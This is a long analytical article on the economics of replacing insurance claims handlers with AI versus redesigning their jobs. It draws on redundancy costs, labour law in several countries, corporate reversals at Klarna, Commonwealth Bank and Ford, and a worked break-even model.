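### From freed hours to empty posts

AI leaves each of the 40 handlers with 16 hours of work a week. To end 24 posts, the insurer has to combine those 640 hours into 16 full-time jobs, which it can do if everyone works in one office and any handler can take any claim. If the team is spread over ten offices of four people, each office has 64 hours of work left, which is too much for one person. Each office therefore keeps two people, and the insurer can end only 20 posts. Specialisms divide a team in the same way, for instance when only three handlers know marine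 insurance.

Ravindran and colleagues note that a job tends to disappear when the remaining work is too little or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated role. A handler with 16 hours of work left a week is close to that point, but someone still has to do that work.

Busy weeks also limit how many jobs the firm can cut. Before automation, each handler spent six hours a week on calls, and when a storm doubled the number of calls, they could let data entry and letters wait a few days. AI now does most of the work that could wait. With 16 handlers, each would spend 15 hours of an ordinary week on calls, 10 on disputes and 15 on checking, and a storm that doubled the calls would raise the total to 55 hours. With 20 handlers, the same storm would mean a 44-hour week, which a little overtime would cover. Absences also hurt a small team more, since four people off sick are a quarter of a team of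 16 but a tenth of a team of 40.

The insurer might therefore cut 20 jobs and save $1.2 million a year, instead of the $1.44 million calculated from the hours. In ordinary weeks, the 20 people who stay would each have about eight spare hours, which they could use to call customers whose claims have stalled.

### What ending a post costs

In the example, each redundancy costs $36,000:

| Component | Cost per post | How the insurer arrives at it |
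|---|---|---|
| Severance | $18,000 | About 20 weeks' pay, or two weeks for each of ten years' service |
| Notice and consultation | $6,000 | Four weeks' employment cost with little work to do, plus managers' and lawyers' time |
| Lost knowledge and disruption | $6,000 | Slower work by the people who stay |
| Possible rehiring | $6,000 | A 30% chance of spending $20,000 to refill the post |
| Total | $36,000 | |

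Severance depends heavily on who leaves. On the same terms, a handler with two years' service would receive about $3,500, so the newest staff are the cheapest to let go. A firm that chooses them for that reason will later run short of experienced staff. If it asks for volunteers instead, the first to come forward may be those who can most easily find another job.

Notice pay counts as a cost of redundancy only for the weeks when the handler is no longer doing useful work. If AI is not yet running and the handler is still settling claims, the insurer is getting work for that pay and should leave those weeks out.

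Lost knowledge is the hardest component to estimate. At $6,000 each, 20 redundancies would cost $120,000 in lost knowledge, equivalent to each of the 20 remaining handlers losing four hours a week for a year. That could happen if they take over half-finished disputes and can no longer ask the colleague who knew the file. With only eight redundancies, the same $6,000 per post would equal one lost hour a week for each of the 32 who stay. A firm making deep cuts should therefore be cautious about using a per-post estimate based on smaller ones.

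Some of the work lost in a redundancy was never in anyone's job description. In Bussewitz (2026), *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes how employees hold impromptu meetings, sense other people's moods and build trust within a team. Firms don't record this work, so they don't notice that they are cutting it. The time logs behind the insurer's 60% wouldn't include it either.

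At $5,000 a month, the saving covers the $36,000 in a little over seven months. But the allowance for rehiring understates the cost of a mistake, because refilling a post also ends the saving. An insurer that refills a post has spent $30,000 on the redundancy and $20,000 on the new handler, so it loses money if it does so within ten months, even before counting customers who left in the meantime.

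### When replacement by AI is a lawful reason

The law limits how much of this cost a firm can avoid. In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a post as redundant if the employer needs fewer people to do work of a particular kind. AI can therefore be a lawful reason for redundancy even if the employer isn't losing money. An employer that plans 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must first consult a union or elected representatives for at least 30 days, or 45 days if it plans 100 or more. The insurer's 20 posts would meet the lower threshold. It would also have to consider other suitable jobs in the business, or a tribunal could find the dismissals unfair. The statutory minimum payment for ten years' service is below the $18,000 in the example.

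German law leaves the decision to automate largely to the employer but puts more conditions on the dismissals. Under the Protection Against Dismissal Act, which covers workplaces with more than ten employees, a firm must show that operational needs rule out keeping the person. It can't do that if it has a suitable vacancy, including one the person could fill after reasonable retraining. When it chooses among similar employees, it must weigh length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. If there is a works council, an elected staff body, the firm must hear its views before each dismissal and usually has to negotiate a compensation plan for larger cuts. The Act's suggested severance for an employee who accepts dismissal without going to court is half a month's pay per year of service, or about $19,000 for a handler with ten years' service.

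Most American employers can end a job for any reason that the law does not specifically prohibit, such as discrimination. Federal law doesn't require severance pay or an offer of other work. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, generally those affecting at least 50 people at one site, so it wouldn't cover the insurer's 20. Some states require severance pay. New Jersey, for example, requires a week's pay per year of service in mass layoffs.

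Courts in China have ruled more directly on AI than courts elsewhere. Article 40 of China's Labour Contract Law lets employers dismiss a worker, with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, if a major change in objective circumstances has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have failed to agree on new terms. Employers have argued that AI is such a change, but courts and arbitrators have mostly rejected this argument in the cases published so far.

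The best-known ruling came from Hangzhou in April 2026. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), a technology company paid a man surnamed Zhou 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month to check the output of AI models. When AI took over the work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that a major change usually means something like a relocation or merger, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. WYSU's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) also describes an earlier Beijing case in which arbitrators ruled for a map data worker because switching to AI was the company's own business choice.

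A company in Guangzhou abolished a graphic designer's post, arguing that AI could do the work, and created a broader design post at the same time. According to 赵, 陈 and 张 (2026) in *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, the judge said AI could in principle count as a major change, but only if it replaced the work in a way the employer could neither foresee nor control. The job's function would also have to be permanently gone, with no reasonable way to keep the person through training or a transfer. The company said it had offered the designer the new post but had no evidence, and the court found that it had negotiated only about money.

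The consultation also has to be real. In Yantai, a company replaced a cashier's post with an automated finance system after nine years. 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工 法院：用人单位构成违法解除劳动合同* (2026) reports that the company had judged the cashier unfit for its vacancies before the talks began, then told the cashier it would not pursue a transfer. The company's union had objected in writing. The court ordered the company to pay another 78,000 yuan.

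Under these rulings, Chinese firms can still replace people with AI, for example by negotiating departures or leaving posts empty when somebody resigns. But an employer that dismisses people unlawfully owes them twice the standard compensation. If the insurer's $18,000 were that standard payment, losing in court would raise the cost of each redundancy from $36,000 to $54,000. The judges' reasoning also gives employers a reason to try retraining and transfers before dismissal.

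Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that a revised European Union directive will require consultation before decisions like these and will enforce this with financial penalties.

### Three cuts that went wrong

The 30% chance of rehiring represents failures that several large companies have already had. Commonwealth Bank of Australia discovered its mistake fastest. In July 2025 it announced that a voice bot had made 45 customer service posts redundant. The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, as National Technology's *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI* reports. The union took the dispute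 to the workplace tribunal.

In August the bank withdrew the redundancies and admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reports that the 45 employees could keep their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week seems too small for the cut. For those calls to fill the time of 45 people working 40 hours a week each, the average call would have to take 54 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons that it didn't publish, but this check takes a minute and should come before an announcement. Because the staff were still there, the bank could reverse the decision without recruiting anybody.

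Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took much longer to change course. Heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that in February 2024 Klarna announced its chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time agents with equal customer satisfaction. That December, the company said it had hired nobody in the previous year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in the decision and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

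An outside test suggests that Klarna's count of 700 full-time jobs may be too high. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who found that the bot recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to human support. A bot like that can close many simple queries, but the ones that remain take longer, so a company that converts the closed queries into full-time jobs will overstate what it has replaced.

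Ford's case is larger but harder to interpret. The carmaker had increasingly relied on automated quality control, and many of its most experienced engineers left before anyone had built their knowledge into the systems. Stan (2026), in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, reports that the tools then amplified weak inputs in cases where engineers would have caught design flaws.

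Over three years Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers, who trained junior staff and rebuilt the tools to flag defects before parts reached the assembly line. Ford's chief executive puts the resulting savings on warranties and recalls at hundreds of millions of dollars (Cabili, 2026, *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*). Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in an annual survey of new-car quality.

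The 350 include new hires and promotions as well as returning staff, and Ford was vague about why the veterans had left, so the case doesn't show that an AI layoff failed. It does show that losing experienced people can cost far more than recruiting replacements, and that the loss can take years to appear. A phone queue gets longer within days, but an insurer that loses the people who best estimate repair costs may overpay for a year before anybody notices.

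### A cut that lasted

Klarna kept most of its headcount reduction after changing its mind. The company had shrunk by more than a thousand people, and Ivanova reports that in May 2025 it was still not replacing those who left, apart from freelance customer service agents, of whom it had two. Siemiatkowski also planned for flexible remote workers to replace the agents Klarna used through outside firms, so part of the recruitment was a change in who supplied the labour. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that he soon explained that the company was not giving up on AI in customer service.

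The quality problem Siemiatkowski described was in Klarna's customer service, where people wanted somebody to talk to. Elsewhere, the company shrank by leaving posts empty, which avoids severance and gives managers time to notice a gap before the next person goes. This evidence runs only to mid-2025, and a shrinking company may also be doing less. Still, the pattern matches the long decline in bank tellers, which lasted because customers had stopped coming to the counter.

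Public cases are a poor guide to how often cuts last. Reporters are more likely to cover a reversal than a cut that works. The bias also runs the other way, because companies that quietly rehire have little reason to announce it, as Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells employment tests, points out in Bussewitz's report.

### What surveys of regret can add

The consultancy Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted laying people off for AI, and it expects firms to quietly reverse half of such layoffs by rehiring offshore or at much lower pay. The first figure is managers' opinion and the second is a forecast. A manager can regret a layoff because it was painful or came too early and still not refill the post. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports other studies in which about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the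 decision. That figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many companies rehired.

SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), nearly one in five of the American respondents said that an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, so that share would be about 30 million people, whereas Bussewitz describes AI-related job cuts as affecting tens of thousands. Many respondents must have understood the question more loosely than SHL intended.

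About half of the people surveyed would want a substantial pay rise before they returned, 42% would want assurances about job security and 40% would want to know how the employer would use AI in the role. Paying a returning handler 10% more would add $4,600 a year, or nearly $14,000 over three years, to the insurer's $20,000 cost of rehiring. The insurer might instead hire someone new for less, as Forrester expects, and pay to train them.

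None of these surveys measures the chance that the insurer will refill a particular post. If a third of firms rehire and those firms refill half of the posts they cut, the chance for any one post is about 17%, and the cost of a redundancy falls from $36,000 to about $33,000. If Forrester's forecast is right and the chance is 50%, the cost rises to $40,000. The estimate of $36,000 therefore doesn't depend much on the surveys. The larger risk is to the saving, because the insurer will keep the $60,000 a year it expects from each post only while the post stays empty.

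## Redesigning a role and counting what it costs

The insurer can also keep all 40 handlers and change the job. It then pays no severance, but the wage bill stays at $2.4 million a year, so the freed hours have to go into work that is worth the wages. Such reorganisation can pay well: people at the 58 companies Anthropic interviewed said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved it. A firm that redesigns a role has to:

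1. pick the tasks that stay with people
2. decide who checks the AI's work, and how
3. add work that the freed hours can do
4. set the skill and pay level of the new role
5. train the people who will do it
6. change their targets
7. measure whether output has risen.

### Filling the week again

The insurer has already decided that handlers will keep taking calls and settling disputes, and that AI will do most of the rest.

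Each kind of output then needs a named person to check it and a rule for how to do so. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) lists clear owners for errors among its six conditions for a successful redesign, and warns that AI can speed up the first draft while adding work in checking, handling exceptions and recovering from failures. At the insurer, the handler who will talk to the customer checks every refusal against the policy before it goes out, reads the letters, and looks at the data entries the software has flagged. The insurer can also add a few claims with known mistakes to the queue each month to see whether handlers still catch them.

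That leaves 24 hours a week to fill. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, describes firms that gave generative AI the simple tasks that were keeping people from more valuable work. The hours are easy to fill if such work is already waiting, but otherwise the firm has to invent it. At Anthropic, a team that wrote short text for the company's website handed the writing to AI in spring 2026 and moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Few insurers need that many people to write tests, but their staff could call back customers who are still waiting and challenge garages that overcharge.

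| Task | Hours a week before | Hours a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from claimants | 6 | 6 |
| Disputed claims | 4 | 4 |
| Data entry | 12 | 1 (checking) |
| Cover checks | 8 | 3 (checking) |
| Letters | 8 | 2 (checking) |
| Chasing third parties | 2 | 0 |
| Calling customers whose claims have stalled | 0 | 8 |
| Recovering money from whoever caused the damage | 0 | 8 |
| Querying repair invoices | 0 | 5 |
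| Reporting the AI's mistakes and getting them fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Practice on claims done by hand | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Filling the freed hours with new work doesn't make that work worth its cost. On the earlier estimates, only the first 12 freed hours a week bring in more than the $29 an hour they cost. The insurer should start with the 12 most valuable hours and add the others only if the results hold up.

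### The skill and pay of the new role

The new job is harder than the old one. Handlers can no longer recover from a difficult call by typing up forms for an hour, or make up for weak negotiation with fast, accurate data entry.

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* explains how removing tasks from a job affects pay. In their model, workers can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it, and everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks, so the hardest task determines who can hold the job. Removing the easy tasks makes the job more expert, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. Removing the hard tasks does the reverse.

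They tested this on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. To find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, they compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They judged how much expertise a task required from the words in its description, reasoning that rare words found mainly in one field, such as plumbing or engineering, indicate specialised knowledge.

| Occupation | What computers mostly took over | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 |
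|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | Harder tasks, such as checking prices against rules | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Both occupations did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, so their exposure scores would have been similar. The wider data showed the same pattern. Autor and Thompson also found that, separately from task difficulty, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink and those that gained tasks tended to grow.

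The claims handler resembles the accounting clerk. AI takes over mostly the easier work, and handlers still need to know the policies well enough to catch a bad refusal. The insurer should expect to pay more for people who can do the harder work all week. Each handler costs $60,000 a year, of which $46,000 is pay, so a going rate 5% higher would add $2,300 a year per handler, or $92,000 for the team, before payroll tax. Some current handlers may be unable to do the new job, however well the insurer trains them.

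The insurer could also reverse the roles, with AI deciding claims and drafting settlements while people gather documents and read prepared explanations to customers. It could then pay new hires less, but its experienced handlers would have good reason to leave, and if they did, nobody would be left who could tell when the AI was wrong.

The theory's account of employment fits a claims team less well. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for an occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. They accept that jobs for accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each clerk got through more work and customers did not want much more of it. That explanation is more likely to hold in claims, so an insurer may need fewer handlers even if plenty of people could do the harder job.

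### Training, targets and hours that disappear

Training has to cover the new work, such as recovering money from another driver's insurer, and how to read the AI's output critically. It should also vary from worker to worker. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the best agents responded more slowly when they used AI, and more of their customers contacted the service again straight away. The researchers think the tool may have disrupted a routine that already worked. An insurer could let its best negotiators decide when to open the AI's summary of a file.

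Keeping the old targets will also do harm. Suppose the insurer used to count the claims each handler closed in a day. AI now does most of the work on simple claims, so the handler's remaining work is slower, and the easiest way to meet the old target is to hurry people off the phone. Money recovered, renewals and repeat complaints are better measures of the new job.

Counting how often people use the AI is an even worse measure. *When Less Is More* (2026) studied a firm that set its employees a target for using an AI assistant, and many met it by repeating queries or asking about things unrelated to work. When the firm lowered the target, these queries accounted for about 90% of the fall in use. Sales rose among the employees whose individual results the researchers could see. Targets can also creep upwards, because managers who see spare capacity tend to fill it. *Work Design and Multidimensional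 AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) advises managers to state which work they will not add just because AI is available.

Without new work and new targets, the freed hours may not lead to more output. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in mid-2025. People who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. The correlation between the time saved and their own estimates of extra output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly used the saved time for leisure during working hours.

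People are bad at estimating both numbers, and random errors push a correlation towards zero, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger. The savings were also small. In a 40-hour week, 3.8% is about 18 minutes a day, which can turn into longer breaks without anyone deciding that it should. The 24 hours a week in the insurer's example would be much harder to overlook.

Staff may also deliberately hide the time AI saves them. Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed workers for its *Work AI Index*. Of those who reported gains in both productivity and quality, 36% said they concealed how much AI was helping them. Glean attributes this largely to people working around slow or restrictive official systems. Handlers would have a stronger motive if they expected every hour they reported saving to count towards a redundancy. The insurer should therefore tell the team what will happen to their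 jobs before it asks what they have done with the time saved.

To measure how the redesign affects output, a firm with 40 handlers can change the job for 20 of them, chosen at random, and for the other 20 six months later. Comparing this year with last year would mix up the effect of the new role with that of a mild winter.

### What the change costs

In the example, redesign costs $10,000 for each handler, or $400,000 for the team:

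| Component | Cost per handler | How the insurer arrives at it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $4,000 | Two weeks of paid time ($2,300), plus trainers and materials ($1,700) |
| Process and tools | $3,000 | $120,000 for the team, or two people working for a year |
| Output lost while learning | $3,000 | A fifth less work done over 13 weeks |
| Total | $10,000 | |

The two people counted under "process and tools" map how a claim moves through the team, change the claims software so that handlers see what the AI did and why, and write the rules for what the AI must pass on. The total excludes the price of the AI, as the cost of a redundancy did. Lost output covers only the slower work after training, because the two weeks in the classroom are already counted.

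Process and tools cost about the same for a small team as for a large one. If only ten handlers shared the $120,000, that cost would come to $12,000 per handler, and the whole redesign would cost $19,000 per handler. A firm with several similar teams should design the new role once and use it in all of them.

The total also assumes that everyone can do the new job. If four of the 40 still can't do it after training and the insurer ends their posts at $36,000 each, the average cost rises to $13,600. But a firm that cuts posts still has some of these costs, since the remaining handlers also have to learn to work with the AI.

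### The loss before the gain

The $3,000 for lost output is the least certain of the three figures. When firms adopt a major technology, productivity often falls first and later rises above its old level, which economists call the productivity J-curve. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in American factories in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021 and linked them to performance data on tens of thousands of businesses.

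McElheran and colleagues measured total factor productivity, which is output compared with all the labour, equipment and materials that went into it. Plants with one standard deviation more AI use were 1.33% less productive, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences. That comparison may be misleading because plants choose whether to adopt AI, so the researchers also estimated the effect on plants whose adoption depended on whether they had people with AI skills. For these plants, the estimated loss was about 44%. The researchers warn that this estimate doesn't apply to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

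The gains came later, and among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while the sector's employment shrank by 1.5%. These figures cover only businesses that survived the dip, and the data don't show when a typical plant got back to where it started.

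Older plants suffered most of the losses, and about half of their losses came from giving up management practices that had been working. Many of these practices were part of the "lean" approach, in which plants keep stocks low, make problems visible and let workers deal with exceptions as they arise. A claims team has similar practices, such as a short daily morning meeting about stuck claims. Once software produces a report on those claims, a manager may cancel the meeting, and handlers then lose a chance to tell each other things like which garage always answers on a second call.

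The study covers AI in factories before generative AI was widespread, and a claims team has no robots to install, so the study's percentages don't apply directly to claims work. They do suggest that a mild 13-week dip in productivity is an optimistic assumption for an old firm. If handlers worked a fifth more slowly for a whole year, the lost output would cost $12,000 per handler, four times the allowance.

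### What 515 startups did with the same tools

The best experimental evidence that firms benefit from reorganising work comes from Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), *Mapping AI into Production*. They ran an online training programme for 515 fast-growing startups around the world, and every firm got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* puts the credits at about $25,000 per firm and the median team at four people.

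A randomly chosen group of firms also saw case studies of companies that had reorganised production around AI. The other firms spent the same sessions on general lessons in entrepreneurship. One case study covered FazeShift, a startup that handles customers' unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps, in which clerks move information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift had AI do all eight steps, and people handled only the cases the AI flagged.

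Firms that had seen the case studies did better on nearly every measure:

- They found 44% more uses for AI, an average of 8.8 against 6.1, mostly in product development and strategy.
- They completed 12% more tasks. Nielsen reports that almost all of the increase was in internal work such as building products, while meetings with investors and customers stayed level.
- They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, a rise of 11 percentage points.
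- They earned 1.9 times the revenue, with the largest gains among the top tenth of firms.
- Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was unchanged.

Because all the firms had the same tools and training, the difference must come from the case studies and the encouragement that went with them. Kim and colleagues call the obstacle the "mapping problem", the difficulty of finding where in a firm's production AI creates value. Large firms probably have this problem too, perhaps more severely, since few of their people can see a whole process. An insurer with 20 claims teams could test this cheaply by showing ten of them, chosen at random, how another insurer had rearranged its work, and comparing their results with those of the other ten after a year.

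The revenue figure is a much weaker guide for an established firm. Many of these startups were earning very little, and doubling a small revenue is easier than doubling a large one. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, gives the example of one that went from nothing to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. The gains were also concentrated at the top, so a typical firm gained less than the average implies. A team of four has no settled job descriptions, old computer systems or works council, so the startups had hardly any J-curve to get through. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms cope with AI better than old ones.

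The case studies also encouraged more than one kind of change. Kim, Kim and Koning's registration of the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), states that the treated founders would learn to embed AI in their products as well as in their own work. Some of the extra revenue may therefore have come from better products rather than from changes in how firms divided up tasks.

The experiment also did not compare redesign with redundancy. The registration defines labour demand by the skills founders expected to advertise for, so the measure provides little information about existing jobs. Nielsen nevertheless takes the unchanged demand to mean that the same staff achieved more and nobody lost a job. Some of the reorganisation also eliminated roles. One startup in the study, a field services company, rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff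 as a sequence of AI modules. A large firm that copied this would have four kinds of employee to redeploy or lay off.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

A redesigned role moves people from producing work to checking it, and their attention can run out. In the study of Anthropic's staff, Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long people would need to read everything their AI agents wrote in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person, and the share of sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

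This limited Anthropic's gains but didn't cancel them, since engineers' code submissions rose fivefold in six months. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so the waiting is a problem only if it delays valuable work. The agents were also bad at signalling urgency, which is more troublesome for a claims team. One engineer complained that they asked for help with trivial and serious matters in the same tone. If the claims software flags a missing postcode as prominently as a doubtful refusal, handlers will soon ignore both.

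Poor checking can also make customers wait longer even when the average claim takes less time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show this with a standard formula for queues. If claims arrive at random and one handler deals with them in turn, then

average wait = arrival rate × average of (time per claim)² ÷ (2 × share of the handler's time that is free)

Because the formula squares the time per claim, a few very long claims count for much more than many short ones. Suppose a claim arrives every 75 minutes on average and takes an hour to handle without AI, give or take half an hour. With AI, the handler checks each claim for ten minutes but misses a mistake in one claim in 20, and each missed mistake later takes ten hours to fix. A 15-minute check misses half as many.

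| How the handler works | Average time per claim | Handler's time in use | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 minutes | 80% | 150 minutes |
| AI with a 10-minute check | 40 minutes | 53% | 267 minutes |
| AI with a 15-minute check | 30 minutes | 40% | 108 minutes |

With the ten-minute check, the handler is less busy, but customers wait nearly 80% longer because every ten-hour repair holds up all the claims behind it. A manager who looked only at the time per claim would report a success. The insurer can shorten these delays by passing the repairs to a colleague, an option the single-queue formula leaves out.

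Bartolucci and Vivo also show, in theory, that reviewers who want to keep the queue short will check less as it grows, since each minute of checking delays everybody who is waiting. Any handler who has worked through the week after a storm will recognise this. The insurer should decide in a quiet month which checks nobody may skip, with checks on refusals as the top priority.

### How new handlers learn

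The tasks that AI takes over are often the ones beginners learned the job on. A new claims handler used to spend the first year on data entry and simple cover checks, while a senior colleague corrected the mistakes. After a few hundred burst-pipe claims, the handler knew which clauses caused trouble. The redesigned job requires that knowledge from the start, because the handler has to judge the AI's reading of a policy.

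Software engineering has run into the same difficulty early. Hochstein reads the Anthropic study, which found a falling share of junior technical hires, as a warning that an industry that stops training juniors will eventually have no seniors. A column in Deseret News (2025) adds that juniors with jobs may lose the supervised apprenticeship that prepares them for senior roles. Informal teaching may shrink too, since some engineers in an earlier Anthropic study said they collaborated less with colleagues as they worked more with AI. So far these worries are inferences, and it will take years to find out whether people who trained alongside AI make worse seniors. By then, a firm that guessed wrong would have few people left to teach the next group.

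The insurer can guard against this by having beginners do some claims entirely by hand. If four handlers leave each year and their four replacements each spend five hours a week on such claims, the time costs $7,500 a head, or $30,000 a year. That money is already in the wage bill, so the insurer gives up the other work the beginners could have done in those hours. A senior handler then compares the beginner's answer with the AI's, which tests both. Experienced handlers have two hours of practice a week for a similar reason, because people who only approve cover checks will gradually forget how to do one.

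## Setting the threshold with a worked calculation

The insurer now knows how much of its team's time AI frees, what that time could earn, and what redundancy and redesign cost. It can use these figures to work out how many posts, if any, to cut. The rule for doing so was made up for this example, and most of the inputs are invented, but it is still useful for finding out which inputs matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
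|---|---|---|
| w | Yearly cost of one handler | $60,000 |
| T | Years over which the insurer counts gains and costs | 3 |
| D | One-off cost of ending a post | $36,000 |
| R | One-off cost of redesigning the role, per handler | $10,000 |
| s | Share of the team's time that AI frees | 60% |
| a | Value of the first freed hour, divided by its cost | 1.6 |
| b | Rate at which that value falls as AI frees more time | 2 |

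As before, each freed hour is worth less than the last. When AI has already freed a share s of the team's time, the next hour is worth a − bs times its $29 cost. The formulas use fractions instead of percentages, so 60% is 0.6 and b is 2 rather than the earlier 0.02. The comparison leaves out the cost of the AI because it is the same in every plan. The insurer chose three years because the AI will probably have improved enough by then to make the figures out of date.

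### The break-even share

Ending a post saves w × T = $180,000 over three years but costs $36,000 at the start. The insurer keeps $144,000, or 80% of what it would have paid the handler. So an hour that it saves by cutting posts is worth less than the full hourly cost:

c = 1 − D ÷ (w × T) = 1 − 36,000 ÷ 180,000 = 0.8

The insurer should put a freed hour to new work as long as the work is worth more than 0.8 times the hour's cost, and save the hour as wages once it is worth less. The changeover comes where a − bs = c, which gives the break-even share:

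s* = (a − c) ÷ b = (1.6 − 0.8) ÷ 2 = 40%

When the insurer includes the $36,000 cost of redundancy, this share rises from 30% to 40%, a difference equal to the time of four handlers.

AI frees 60% of the team's time, equal to 24 full-time posts. The insurer should therefore use the first 16 posts' worth, or 40% of the team's time, for new work and end the other eight posts. The 32 remaining handlers would each spend 20 hours a week on calls, disputes and checking, and 20 on the new work.

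The formula omits the redesign cost R because the insurer pays it once, whether handlers then spend 10 or 20 hours a week on new work. R matters only in deciding whether to redesign the role at all.

The answer is a split because the value of freed time falls gradually. If every freed hour were worth the same, b would be zero and the insurer would either use all the hours or save them all. Banerjee and colleagues' model gives all-or-nothing answers for a similar reason. The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) also gives a split, but because each further task is harder to hand to AI than the one before. A firm stops when the next task would cost more to integrate than it saves. Every task the firm automates eliminates a worker's job, because the model doesn't let firms give the worker something else to do.

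*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs, and its dismissal rule leaves out the same option. A firm dismisses a worker when the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, added up over 12 periods, is larger than the cost of firing. An insurer that followed a rule like this would cut all 24 posts, because spending $36,000 to save $180,000 is worthwhile if the alternative is paying people to do nothing.

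### Three plans over three years

To check the formula, the insurer can calculate the totals for three plans. Only the new work is hard to value, because each hour is worth less than the last. The value falls in a straight line, so the insurer can average the values of the first and last hours. If it uses all 24 posts' worth of time, the value runs from 1.6 down to 0.4 and averages 1.0, so the work is worth 24 × $180,000 = $4.32 million. If it uses 16 posts' worth, the value runs from 1.6 down to 0.8 and averages 1.2, so the work is worth 16 × $180,000 × 1.2 = $3.46 million.

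| | Cut 24 posts | Keep everyone | Cut 8 posts and redeploy 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers who stay | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Value of new work | $0 | $4.32m | $3.46m |
| Wages saved | $4.32m | $0 | $1.44m |
| Cost of redundancies | −$0.86m | $0 | −$0.29m |
| Cost of redesign | $0 | −$0.40m | −$0.40m |
| Gain over three years | $3.46m | $3.92m | $4.21m |

The mixed plan is worth $288,000 more than keeping everyone. Ending the last eight posts saves $1.15 million after severance and the other costs, while keeping them would produce work worth only $864,000, an average of 0.6 times its cost.

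The mixed plan's cost in the table includes redesigning all 40 jobs, although eight of the handlers leave. Counting only the 32 who stay would lower the estimate by at most $80,000 and widen the plan's lead. The table includes no redesign cost for the plan to cut 24 posts, which makes that plan look better than it is, because the 16 remaining handlers also have to learn to work with the AI.

It is also hard to carry out, because 16 handlers could not cope with a storm and the insurer can safely end only 20 posts. Cutting 20 posts, redesigning the job and using the spare time for the most valuable calls would bring in about $3.56 million. This mixed plan handles storms much better, because the 32 handlers can put off half their week's work until the phones go quiet.

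### When keeping everyone beats cutting everyone

Some firms rule out a mixture. They may have promised that nobody will lose a job, or the board may want one simple decision. For them, keeping everyone is better than ending every freed post if

(a − c) × s − b × s² ÷ 2 > R ÷ (w × T)

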